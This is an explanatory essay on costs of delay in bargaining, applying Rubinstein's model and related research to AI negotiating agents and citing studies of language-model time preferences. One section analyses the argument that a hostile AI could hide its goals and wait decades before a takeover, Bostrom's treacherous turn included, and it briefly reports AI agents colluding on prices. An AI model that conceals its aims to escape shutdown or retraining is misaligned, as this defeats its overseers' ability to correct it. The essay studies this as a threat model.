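# Do AI agents bear lower costs of delay than humans?

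## What a cost of delay is and why it decides bargains

In a negotiation, the cost of delay is everything a party loses because agreement or action comes later. Economists treat it as a main source of bargaining power because the side that loses less by waiting can hold out for better terms, and the other side, knowing this, tends to grant them. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. They do not age or get tired, so some writers infer that they can outwait any human. Whether they can depends on how much an agent loses by waiting compared with the person on the other side.

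*Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes AI agents that may soon haggle with each other over a used bicycle without consulting their users. Suppose that only the buyer uses an agent to negotiate. The seller, who is moving to another city at the end of the month, would accept anything above €200, and the buyer would pay up to €300. Any price in between makes both better off than no sale. The €100 between their limits is the surplus, the gain that an agreement creates and that the parties divide.

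The agent offers €220, the seller asks for €280, and neither moves. In this standoff, each side gains if the other gives way, and both lose something until one of them does. The seller has to keep answering messages as moving day approaches. The buyer, who is the agent's principal (the person or firm on whose behalf it acts), walks to work in the meantime. The agent uses a little computing power.

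If delay cost them nothing, two bargainers might never agree. Muthoo (2000) points out in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* that they would have no incentive to compromise, since each could keep demanding the best terms forever.

### Three ways in which waiting costs something

The most familiar cost of delay is discounting. People and firms value a later payoff less than the same payoff now, and the discount rate is the yearly rate at which the value falls. The discount factor expresses this per round of bargaining, as the fraction of its value a payoff keeps when it comes one round later. For a party with a discount factor of 0.90, €100 in the next round is worth €90 now. Muthoo traces differences in impatience to income, wealth and the market interest rate, and gives the example of the long-term unemployed, who may accept work at almost any wage.

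A party may also bear a running cost, which is what it must spend per unit of time to keep the standoff going. In a wage dispute, Muthoo notes, the union draws on its strike fund and the firm on its stock of finished goods, so whichever side has saved up more can last longer. Margaret Thatcher's government had the Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before it faced the miners' union. A running cost does not depend on the size of the prize, so it can lead the parties to break off at once, which never happens with discounting alone. In *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs*, Cramton (1991) found that a buyer and a seller who bear both costs do this when the possible gain is too small to justify the expense of bargaining.

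A party may also lose its position while it waits. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that this happens, for example because a person dies or an operator shuts an AI system down. An outside event can also hurt both parties, as when two firms are arguing over the returns from a new technology and a third discovers a better one. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) treats time preference and the risk of breakdown as separate reasons to settle, and models each. When there is a risk of breakdown, even parties who don't mind waiting have a reason to agree, because any refusal could end the negotiation.

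### Rubinstein's alternating offers

Economists long attributed the division of a surplus to "bargaining ability" (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein 1989, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*). *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein 1982) gave an exact answer that depends on how patient each side is. In its model of alternating offers, one party proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, a round passes and the refuser makes a counter-offer, and so on without a deadline. Each party knows the other's preferences, and neither believes a threat that the other would not want to carry out when the time came.

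The solution follows from what a refusal is worth. Call the first proposer side 1, and write d1 and d2 for the two discount factors. Let x be the share that side 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that side 2 keeps when it proposes. By refusing, side 2 can get y one round later, which is worth d2·y today. Side 1 must offer that much and has no reason to offer more, so 1 − x = d2·y. The same argument with the roles swapped gives 1 − y = d1·x. Together the two equations yield side 1's share:

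x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2)

Suppose the bicycle buyer's side has a discount factor of 0.95, the seller has 0.90, and the agent makes the first offer. The buyer's side then gets 0.10/0.145 of the surplus, or about 69%, and the price is €231. A seller who refuses can get about €34.50 of surplus in the next round, but after the wait this is worth €31, which the agent has already offered. Part of the 69% comes from going first, since the buyer's side would get about 66% if the seller made the first offer.

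In this solution, the parties agree on the first offer, so no delay occurs. The price still depends on what delay would have cost them, so a quick settlement doesn't show that the cost of delay was unimportant.

When offers follow each other quickly, who makes the first one stops mattering. Over a short interval, a party with discount rate r loses about r times the interval. In the fraction that gives side 1's share, the top becomes r2 times the interval and the bottom (r1 + r2) times the interval. The interval cancels, so the share approaches r2/(r1 + r2), as Binmore and colleagues show. A party that discounts at 5% a year gets two thirds of the surplus against one that discounts at 10%, and would get the same share at 1% against 2%. Programs that exchange offers within milliseconds come close to this limit, and making them faster would not improve either side's terms.

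A risk that the whole deal will collapse reduces the more patient party's advantage and moves the split closer to equal. If a chance event may end the talks at hazard rate h and leave both sides with nothing, each side's discount rate r in effect becomes r + h in the rapid-offer case that Binmore and colleagues work out. Parties with discount rates of 2% and 8% would divide the surplus 80 to 20 without this risk, but 56 to 44 with a hazard rate of 20% a year. This holds only if a breakdown hurts both parties equally, because, as Muthoo explains, a party that would fare well after a breakdown has a stronger bargaining position.

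### A fixed cost for every round

Rubinstein also solved the case in which the parties do not discount but each loses a fixed amount for every round without agreement. The result is far more lopsided. The first proposer takes the entire surplus if its cost is lower than the other side's, but keeps only an amount equal to the other side's cost for one round if its cost is higher.

In a hypothetical negotiation over a supply contract with a surplus of €10,000, one side uses an AI agent and pays €9 a round, while the other uses a human negotiator and pays €10. The agent's side gets the whole surplus if it makes the first offer, and all but €9 if the human does. If the two sides instead discounted the future, at rates in the same 9 to 10 ratio, the agent's side would get about 53% of the surplus.

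Suppose the human's side could get €3,000 in a round when the human proposes. One round earlier, the agent proposes and needs to offer only €2,990, because refusing would cost the human's side €10. The agent's side keeps €7,010. One round before that, the human proposes and must leave the agent's side what it would net by refusing, which is €7,010 minus €9, or €7,001. That leaves the human's side €2,999. Every two rounds further back take another euro off the human's share, and with no deadline the reasoning can be repeated until nothing remains.

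Under discounting, the loss from a further delay shrinks along with a party's expected share, but a fixed cost of €10 a round stays the same however little is left to win. A small difference in fixed costs can therefore matter more than a large stake, and the running cost of an AI agent deserves attention even when it looks trivial beside the value of the deal.

The theorem predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. It assumes that each side knows the other's costs exactly, and when those costs are equal, it allows many divisions instead of one, some of them reached only after a delay. Laboratory experiments on bargaining between people have given only limited support to the divisions it predicts.

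### Wars of attrition

When a prize can't be divided, the contest for it may come down to who quits first. In a war of attrition, both sides bear the cost of the time the contest takes, and only the last to quit gets the prize. The model comes from biology. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, analysed animals that posture at each other, for instance over a territory, until one retreats. He called these contests "displays"; the name "war of attrition" appears in Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*.

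No fixed quitting time is stable. If every animal gave up after ten minutes, one that held on for eleven would always win. If every animal held on until its costs exceeded half the value of the prize, all would lose on average, and one that left immediately would do better. Maynard Smith found that the stable strategy between equals is to quit at random, with a constant chance of giving up at each moment. Each contestant then wins half the time and bears an average cost of half the prize's value, so the expected gain is zero. The contestants actually bear the cost of delay, whereas in Rubinstein's model delay is a threat that nobody has to carry out.

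Ordinary bargaining can turn into such a contest. *Costly Bargaining as a War of Attrition* (Karagözoğlu and Rachmilevitch, 2018) models two parties who must each pay a fixed cost per period to stay in the talks. Neither can see whether the other has paid, and if only one drops out, the other takes everything. When this cost is small enough, every symmetric equilibrium is a war of attrition. The bicycle seller is in a similar position if the buyer's agent goes quiet, because the seller can't easily tell whether the agent is holding out or the buyer has switched it off.

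### Cheap compared with what?

In all of these models, a party's cost of delay matters mainly in comparison with the other side's. The rapid-offer formula depends on the ratio of the two discount rates, and the fixed-cost result depends on which party's cost is smaller. For wars of attrition, the University of Maryland lecture slide *Asymmetric war-of-attrition* compares each side's ratio of prize value to cost, though *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) shows that each side's expectations about the other can also matter. Muthoo concludes that a party can gain by lowering its own cost of haggling or by raising its opponent's.

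Whether an AI agent's low cost of delay helps it in a bargain therefore depends on the other side's cost. Suppose delay costs the bicycle buyer's side 50 cents a day. That is very little compared with the cost to a seller who has to be out of the flat by the end of the month, but it could well be more than the cost to a seller who is in no hurry and still rides the bicycle every day. Muthoo calls the benefit a party gets while talks continue its "inside option", and gives the example of a homeowner who lives in the house she is trying to sell. Evidence that an agent is cheap to run can't show which side has the advantage without an estimate of what the same wait costs the person or firm on the other side.

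An agent's own statement about its patience is weak evidence too. Maynard Smith observed that if animals could win contests by announcing how long they would last, the only rational choice would be to announce that they would go on for ever. An agent can easily make the same claim, whether or not it is true.

Patience also gives a bargainer less advantage when the other side has a better offer elsewhere. In Muthoo's account, a firm offer from another buyer has no effect if it is below the price that bargaining would produce anyway, but a higher offer sets a minimum price. If the bicycle would otherwise sell for €231, a rival bid of €225 would not help the seller, but a bid of €250 would force the agent to match it, however long its side could wait.

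### Agents with a principal, and systems with aims of their own

The kind of AI agent determines whose costs belong in the comparison. The bicycle buyer's agent bargains for a principal, and companies already use agents this way to negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Xie's *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) models sales in which both sides delegate to agents and constrain them. A buyer may set a spending cap or a minimum estimated surplus, and a seller may limit discounts or require revenue targets. In such cases the principal bears most of the cost of delay, by going without the bicycle or running short of parts.

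The other case is a system that pursues aims no user gave it. In its strong form, this case is hypothetical. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an essay on AI risk, describes an "immortal digital entity" that gains by planning over spans that people hardly consider. No principal bears the cost of delay here, so the loss has to be measured against the system's own aims. The system loses if the outcome comes later, or if it never comes because the operators shut the system down or retrain it first. The wait becomes a standoff only when the system openly holds out for something and its operators refuse. While the wait is hidden, they do not know that there is anything to concede.

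## The argument that AI can afford to wait, and whether AI discounts the future less

In the IAI essay on a rogue superintelligence, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a highly advanced system with hostile aims might wait for decades rather than attempt the sudden takeover that most people discussing AI catastrophe imagine. In the meantime it would earn people's trust and become part of the energy grids, financial systems and supply chains they rely on. By the time it acted openly, people would depend on it too heavily to resist.

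The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an earlier version of the idea, the "treacherous turn", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to win. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies this reasoning to an AI whose main goal is to preserve itself. As long as people are more powerful, such a system does best to hide its goals. It might make a deal that benefits both sides, but the deal would probably last only until the system could take over.

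In a treacherous turn, the system waits because acting early would fail, and the wait could be short. Yampolskiy makes the further claim that a very long wait would hardly bother an AI, to which even decades "might seem inconsequential". His essay rests this on the AI's functional immortality, its long-term goals and the leverage it would gain over time. The argument is stronger with two more premises, about the cost of idling and about fatigue. In full, it has five:

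1. AI does not age. A person may die before a long standoff ends, so this premise concerns the hazard of losing one's position.
2. Idling costs an AI almost nothing. This concerns the running cost.
3. An AI feels no fatigue or boredom and faces no political pressure. Fatigue and boredom are running costs for people, while political pressure is mostly a hazard, since a leader can lose office during a standoff.
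4. An AI discounts the future little. This concerns time preference.
5. An AI's strength grows while it waits. This is a gain from delay, which offsets the costs.

One high cost of delay can outweigh low costs of other kinds. A system that ran for free and never got bored would still settle early if it valued next year's payoff at half of today's. The fourth premise therefore needs separate evidence.

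### Agelessness and goal horizons

People discount the future partly because they might die before it arrives. Someone who has a 1% chance of dying each year, and who would discount at 2% a year even if sure to survive, has a total discount rate of about 3%. Without that risk, the rate would fall to about 2%. An AI that doesn't age lacks this reason to discount, but it could still discount at 60% a year for other reasons, however long it could live.

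The discount rate would have to be very low for a delay of decades not to matter. At 5% a year, an outcome 30 years away keeps only 22% of its value. At 1% it keeps 74%, and at 0.1% it keeps 97%.

A system may also care about outcomes only up to a certain point in the future, known as its goal horizon. If an agent's only aim is to get a piece of software through its tests by tonight, it gains nothing by holding out for better terms next year, even if its hardware would last for decades.

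### The discount factor in reinforcement learning

Many AI systems do contain an explicit discount factor at one stage of their development. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to reward. The developers choose a discount factor, written gamma (γ), usually between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps later counts for γ^t of its value, so training tries to maximise

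r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + …

where r0 is the reward now, r1 the reward one step later, and so on. If every reward is 1 and γ is below 1, the sum comes to 1/(1 − γ). This number is called the effective horizon. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 steps when γ is 0.999. Rewards beyond it still count, but less and less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value.

The horizon is measured in steps, and a step can last any amount of time. A hundred steps last ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, but more than three months for a program that makes one decision a day.

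γ is a setting of the training procedure rather than a measure of the trained system's patience. It determines how much credit an action gets for a later reward, and so which behaviour the training strengthens. After training, the system acts on whatever habits or aims it has acquired, and these need not include a preference for rewards within 100 steps. A delivery robot might learn to keep its battery charged because this brings reward within the effective horizon, and continue to do so when the benefit comes much later.

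When developers use reinforcement learning on language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents, they often set the discount factor γ to 1, so a reward at the end of a task counts in full. The training episode ends with the task, and nothing that happens afterwards affects the reward. Setting γ to 1 therefore doesn't mean that the model cares as much about the year 2100 as about today.

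### Whether training produces long-term goals

Some sceptics about deceptive AI argue that training does not readily produce goals that reach beyond the current training episode. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Training scores each prediction separately, so the model gains nothing by doing worse on one word to do better on a later one. Later stages adjust the model in small steps, each of which improves its results on the current batch of examples. If a model gave up reward in the current episode for something after it, its score would fall, and training would weaken that tendency.

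There is also no obvious gradual route to a long horizon. Pretending to cooperate benefits a system only if it cares more about what it could do after escaping oversight than about everything it could do before. Making a short horizon slightly longer does not reach that point, so it brings no extra reward and training does not reinforce it. To train a goal spanning decades directly, developers would seem to need decades of data and a way to tell which early action caused a late result.

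The main reply is that developers now train for long tasks directly. An agent may take hundreds of steps on a software project and get a reward only if the finished program works. This training favours systems that give up something early on for a better result later. The sceptics expected developers to do this, but thought that models would first learn from shorter tasks what their developers wanted, and that long-term goals would then build on the intended ones.

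A reward at the end of a three-day project gives a system no direct reason to care about the next thirty years. Whether it comes to care depends on how the goal it learned carries over to new situations. The goal "make this program work" ends when the program works, but "increase the company's market share" has no end date, and a system that adopted it as its own aim could pursue it for decades even if no training episode had lasted a week. Training on long tasks makes such open-ended goals more likely, but the length of the tasks does not measure how far into the future the system's goals extend.

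### What language models choose

Economists measure people's patience by having them choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 language models a similar choice, to make for a user, between $100 now and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. The study varied the larger amount in small steps, asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options half the time. The yearly discount rate that best fitted the choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models were fairly consistent. In a further test of six of the models, giving the user any of 36 different names had no significant effect.

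At these rates, an outcome 30 years away would lose most of its value, keeping 32% at 3.8% a year and only 3% at 11.4%. The rates also differ enough between models that, if they determined the result of a rapid exchange of offers, GPT-5 mini would get three quarters of the surplus in a bargain with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

But the rates may not describe the models' own patience, because the models were choosing for a user. Even a perfectly patient user should take $100 now over $102 in a year if a bank pays 4% interest, so discounting at 4% or 5% may be sound financial advice.

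A comparison with people gives the fourth premise more support. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard 27-question test of people's discounting. The test assumes that a sum A, paid after D days, is worth A/(1 + k·D) now, so a higher k means more impatience. For people, k was about 0.013, so a payment loses half its value if it comes 77 days later. For the language models, k was below 0.005, so the same loss takes more than 200 days. But the models' patience was not stable, since reasoning step by step before answering made a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient.

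In hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows, instead of at a constant rate. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found this pattern in GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums up to 60 months later, and the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The paper concludes that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But a model that fits the curve can still be impatient, because a hyperbolic curve can start out very steep.

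Hyperbolic discounting can also undermine a plan to wait. Suppose k is 0.013 and the choice is between $100 in 365 days and $130 in 395 days. Today the two are worth about $17 and $21, so the later payment is better. A year later, the $100 is available immediately, while the $130 is still 30 days away and worth about $94. A system with these preferences might plan to wait for the larger reward, then take the smaller one once it was immediately available.

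### How stable the answers are

In other tests, models' choices don't fit any normal pattern of discounting. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a smaller sum today or a later one of roughly $25, $55 or $85. A model that discounts normally would choose the later sum more often when it is larger and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models did not, including several that reason before they answer, so a discount rate fitted to their choices means very little.

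Some models choose the later sum because they handle dates badly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the $20,000 could meet. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. The best models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

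Instructions can also change the answers. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models to choose between small payments, such as 20 cents in one week or in four weeks. The answers corresponded to discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95. Adding one sentence that told the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented had a large effect on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini. The others responded much less, and some, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future. The two reasoning models also made patient choices when told to act as an AI and less patient ones when told to be a human living through a national disaster, so these tests partly measure the role the model is playing.

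The effect of roles was even larger in an AI version of the marshmallow test. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports 19,200 runs with agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An agent could eat a treat for a reward of 1 or wait 20 simulated minutes for a reward of 2. About 76% waited to the end, and half of the rest ate at the very start. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for agents playing a child as for those playing an adult. When the experimenters removed the descriptions of age and appetite, almost every agent waited.

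The agents had nothing to endure while they waited. Each "minute" was only a line of text marking that another minute had passed, and waiting doubled the reward and had no drawback. Any agent that could tell which reward was larger therefore had good reason to wait, whether or not it was patient.

Models are inconsistent even about delays that affect someone else. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and Goethals (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, found that models might accept €1 for a user to wait ten hours, or refuse €1,000 for no wait. Putting the question in the first person could change the decision. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models how much a user should accept for a 60-minute delay in each of 193 countries. Mistral-Large-3's averages for the continents were between $9 and $18 with two versions of the question, but with a third it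 gave $25, the highest amount allowed, for every country. These answers are about the user's time, so they cannot reveal the model's own discount rate, but they show why it is risky to rely on a single wording.

### Patience or better arithmetic

Models may look more patient than people partly because they make fewer calculation mistakes. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found that people's hyperbolic discounting was closely linked to inconsistent choices and to uncertainty about the right answer. Nearly the same pattern appeared in problems that required similar calculations but involved no delay. People may therefore look impatient partly because they find delayed payments hard to evaluate.

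In a related theoretical account, the economists Gabaix and Laibson argue that people who can't foresee the future clearly behave as if they were impatient, even if they have no preference for earlier rewards. They argue that such people discount the future less if they are more intelligent, know the subject better or take longer to think. This is the best theoretical support for the fourth premise, and it fits Yampolskiy's remark that researchers often treat patience as a sign of intelligence. A very capable AI should foresee the future more clearly, and so should lose this source of impatience.

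An AI could still discount heavily for other reasons. In tests by Fish and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview applied an interest rate almost perfectly when the user specified one. When the user specified no rate, it discounted at 11.3% a year, the second-highest rate of the 16 models.

### Speed of thought

An AI may also think much faster than a person, which makes it unclear whether it would discount by calendar time or by the amount of thinking it does. Suppose a system does 50 years' worth of human thinking in one calendar year. If it discounts at 3% per year's worth of human thinking, its rate per calendar year is 50 × 3%, or 150%, and a payoff a calendar year away keeps 22% of its value, compared with 97% if it discounts at 3% per calendar year.

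In a negotiation with a person who discounts at 5% a year, the formula for rapid offers gives the AI 3% of the surplus if it discounts by subjective time, and about 63% if it discounts by the calendar. Yampolskiy suggests that decades may seem short to an AI because it may experience time differently from humans. But if the AI discounts by subjective time, its high speed would make decades seem long, since 20 years would contain a thousand years of thought.

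Some evidence from people supports the subjective reading. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* describes an experiment in which people who waited 15 seconds for a computer's advice then made less patient choices than people who waited for a human's. There was no difference when the advice came immediately. The researchers suggest that dealing with a computer speeds up a person's internal clock, so delays feel longer. Reinforcement learning provides a second reason for the subjective reading, because its discount factor, γ, applies to each step. If a trained system did adopt γ as a preference, running it faster would mean more steps, and therefore more discounting, per year.

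For current language models, the calendar reading has better support. The PsyPost article also reports that people's sense of time had less influence when a delay was given as a date, such as October 17, instead of as "one month". Language models learn about delays from dates, timestamps and other text. The blog post *Coding agents sense of time* summarises several studies in which models knew facts about durations but had no sense of their own speed. In one, agents misjudged how long their work took by a factor of five to ten. A system that can't tell how long it has been running can't discount by its own sense of time.

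The relevance of subjective time also depends on the system's goal. If a system cares about how much a factory produces in 2040, thinking faster doesn't change how far away 2040 is. Subjective time would be more relevant to a system that cared about its own experiences. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that subjective time should count when we assess the wellbeing of minds that run faster or slower. But how much wellbeing a year contains is a separate question from how much a mind discounts the following year.

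Even a system that discounted by subjective time could avoid most of the discounting by pausing. If it ran only when a new offer arrived, ten calendar years might amount to only a few subjective hours. The rate of 150% applies only if the system has to keep thinking throughout the wait, for instance to watch for attempts to shut it down.

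## Whose delay counts when an agent negotiates for someone

An agent's principal faces two costs of delay. The first is the attention, working hours or computing power that the negotiation uses up. The second is the loss from not yet having an agreement. An agent can cut the first almost to nothing, but it usually leaves the second unchanged.

### A stopped production line

Suppose a missing part has stopped a factory's production line, costing the factory $10,000 a day. A human buyer who haggles with the supplier costs another $600 a day. An agent does the same work for 50 cents an hour, or $12 a day. The supplier loses $300 for each day without a sale, mostly in its salesperson's time.

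Each day of the standoff costs the factory $10,600 with the human buyer and $10,012 with the agent, or about 6% less. Waiting still costs the factory more than thirty times as much as it costs the supplier, and a supplier who knows about the stopped line can hold out for a high price.

Now suppose the factory has a month's supply of the part on its shelves. The line keeps running, so the only cost of delay is the cost of negotiating. With the human buyer, the factory loses $600 a day and the supplier loses $300, so the supplier has the advantage. With the agent, the factory loses $12 a day and has the advantage instead. In Rubinstein's model with fixed costs, that reversal would shift almost the entire surplus from the supplier to the factory. The agent saves $588 a day in both cases, but this changes who can wait longer only when negotiating makes up most of the cost of delay.

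An agent can help the factory with the stopped line in other ways, though each day without the part still costs the factory just as much. If the agent settles in an hour a negotiation that would have taken two days of phone calls, the factory saves almost $20,000, provided the supplier answers just as quickly. The agent can also ask twenty other suppliers for quotes in the meantime, and a firm offer from one of them limits the price however urgently the factory needs the part.

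### Quick talks and late payments

*Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) separated two costs of delay, the time spent bargaining and the wait for payment, in an experiment with 348 students in California. The students bargained in pairs over $50 by alternating offers. All the bargaining took place in a single session of about an hour and a half, so the time it took was short and the same for everyone. Each refusal, however, postponed the payment by a week for one bargainer and by a month for the other. If they agreed in the third round, the weekly bargainer got the money after two weeks and the monthly bargainer after two months.

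Each side knew its own delay and the other side's. The experimenters assigned the delays at random, so the two groups should have been equally patient by nature. After each refusal, the game also had a 25% chance of ending with nothing for either side.

Weekly bargainers demanded an average of 54.1% of the money in their opening offers, and monthly bargainers demanded 52.1%. In the last five of each student's ten games, the averages were 54.7% and 51.5%. The advantage was statistically significant but less than $2 out of $50. About half of all opening offers were equal splits, and Kim and colleagues attribute the small effect to the appeal of splitting equally.

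The 25% risk probably reduced the advantage too. Suppose a payment loses 1% of its value if delayed a week and 4% if delayed a month. The formula for alternating offers then gives opening demands of 81% for the weekly bargainer and 20% for the monthly one without the risk, and 60% and 55% with it.

The advantage also depended on whether money was available immediately. When all payments started a week late, both groups demanded 53.2% on average. In a third version, both sides lost a week with each refusal, but only one side's payments started a week late. That side demanded more, 53.3% against 51.9%. Most models of patience with a constant discount rate would predict no difference. But if people are especially reluctant to give up money they could have today, a bargainer who can't get any today has less to lose by refusing.

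People did not respond in the same way to differences in natural patience. In an earlier experiment by Manzini (2001), described by Kim and colleagues, proposers learned their opponents' measured discount factors, but their opening offers were almost unrelated to those factors. Kim and colleagues also measured the patience of some of their own subjects and found few significant links between patience and bargaining behavior. The advantage in their experiment came from a difference in delay that both sides could see and easily understand.

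### Strategic and economic patience

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) distinguish two kinds of patience that matter when an AI agent bargains for a principal. Strategic patience is the weight the agent gives to delay when bargaining, which the principal can set in the prompt. Economic patience is the principal's real tolerance for delay, which follows from how much the principal loses by waiting. When people bargain for themselves, one discount factor describes both, because a person who refuses an offer has to wait for the next one. Between agents, a round takes seconds, but the time until the principal has a usable contract depends largely on human review and approval.

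Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. Each agent's prompt stated its own discount factor and the other side's, both between 0.4 and 0.9 per round. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with a copy of itself.

The agents agreed 98.9% of the time, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. With the discount factors in the prompts, they kept 66% of the possible surplus, compared with 96% in the benchmark.

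The cost of those extra rounds to a real principal depends on how long each round takes. At ten seconds a round, the additional 1.73 rounds cost the factory with the stopped line about $2. If a manager has to approve every offer and takes a day each time, the same rounds cost more than $17,000.

Announced patience had a strong effect on how the agents divided the surplus. Liang and Xu report that it accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share explained by four factors: patience, demand, who went first and how capable the model was. But together these factors explained only about 15% of the total variation, and patience alone about 14%. The split also depended on which company had made the model, which the analysis left out. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's.

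Buyers with a discount factor of 0.9 got 71% of the surplus from sellers with 0.4, and buyers with 0.4 got 40% from sellers with 0.9. Theory predicts 91% and 13%, so the agents, like the students, stayed closer to an equal split than predicted. The gap between the two buyer shares, about 31 percentage points, is still much larger than in the students' experiment, partly because the discount factors were much further apart.

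Instructions about patience also change how agents set prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025), two agents priced competing products, and prompts told each to maximise profit over a long or a short period. Prices were about 22% above the competitive level with two patient agents, about 10% above it with one patient and one short-sighted agent, and roughly at that level with two short-sighted agents.

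### Should an agent be more patient than its principal?

A principal could try to get better terms by making its agent more patient than itself. Liang and Xu tested this by varying one agent's discount factor, keeping the other's at 0.9, and valuing the result at the principal's own discount factor. The highest setting was 0.9, so only a principal with a discount factor of 0.7 could choose an agent more patient than itself. The table shows how many of the nine models did best on average with each choice.

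| Principal's discount factor | Role | More patient agent | Equally patient agent | Less patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | – | 4 | 5 |
| 0.9 | Seller | – | 9 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.7 | Seller | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Exaggerating a fairly impatient seller's patience usually led to better results. The exceptions were GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, which did better with the seller's true discount factor. For an equally impatient buyer, GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-Max did best with a discount factor of 0.9, while the two Gemini 3 models did best with 0.4.

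More surprisingly, a patient buyer often did better with a less patient agent. When the agent's patience was set at 0.7 instead of 0.9, the buyer gained 278 units with GPT-4o-mini and 234 with GPT-5-mini. These are large gains, since the study's figures for costs, prices and demand imply a total surplus of about 2,160 units when demand was high and 960 when it was low.

One likely reason is that patient agents haggle for longer. Negotiations took 3.39 rounds on average when both agents had a discount factor of 0.9, but 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. For a principal with a discount factor of 0.9, each extra round reduces the value of the agent's eventual gain by 10%, so a slightly better price may not be worth the wait.

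Liang and Xu also calculated how much a principal could gain by choosing the best setting for each combination of model, demand and first proposer. When the principal's discount factor was 0.9, the average gain was 75 units for buyers and 18 for sellers. When it was 0.7, buyers gained 41 and sellers 67. A real principal should expect less, because these figures come from picking the best of three settings after seeing the results, which can never produce a loss.

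### Why the other side may not believe it

If an agent's patience comes only from a line in its prompt, the other principal can add the same line to their own agent's prompt. When both agents have a discount factor of 0.9, neither has an advantage, and the talks tend to take longer. Liang and Xu kept the other side's setting fixed, so their results do not cover negotiations in which both principals adjust their agents.

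Liang and Xu's agents also knew each other's true settings. In an ordinary negotiation, the supplier's agent would know only what the buyer said about its agent's settings, and Liang and Xu did not test that case.

A supplier that knows the line has stopped can also consider the position of the agent's principal, the factory. The agent's discount factor is a poor guide to how long the factory can hold out, because after two days and $20,000 in losses, the plant manager may well overrule the agent and accept the supplier's price. The factory could prevent this by giving the agent sole authority over the deal. That would make the threat to wait more credible, but the factory would then lose $10,000 a day for as long as the supplier refused to give way.

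Waiting is more convincing than claiming to be patient, because an eager bargainer has more to lose by waiting. In *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, Fong and Waisman (2025) studied millions of eBay negotiations, in which buyers took an average of 6.1 hours to make a counter-offer and sellers took 5.4. Slow bargainers may differ from fast ones in other ways, so they estimated the effect of delay using how long each bargainer had taken in an earlier negotiation with someone else over a different item.

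When sellers took twice as long to reply, buyers were 1.7 percentage points less likely to make another counter-offer. When buyers took twice as long, sellers were 2.1 points less likely to counter and 1.3 points more likely to accept. This fits the theory that people who stand to gain a lot from a deal are in a hurry, so a slow reply suggests that the other person needs the deal less. Fong and Waisman could not determine whether people were delaying for strategic reasons. Doubling a seller's delay also made a sale 1.3 points less likely and raised the final price, relative to the buyer's first offer, by only 74 cents.

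An agent loses almost nothing by staying silent for six hours, but the factory with the stopped line loses $2,500 in that time. The supplier can therefore still infer something about the factory's need from the silence, even though the agent does the waiting. If the factory had plenty of parts in stock, it could let its agent stay silent much longer.

### Disputes that people used to drop

An agent strengthens a person's bargaining position most when nearly all the cost of negotiating was the person's own time. Suppose a phone company owes a customer $60, and getting it back takes three hours of forms, emails and waiting on hold. If the customer's time is worth $25 an hour, the refund costs $75 to pursue, so the customer gives up. The company can expect this and has little reason to pay. An agent that reduces the customer's part to ten minutes brings the cost down to about $4. Getting the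 $60 a month late matters little to the customer, who can now keep the dispute going as long as the company can.

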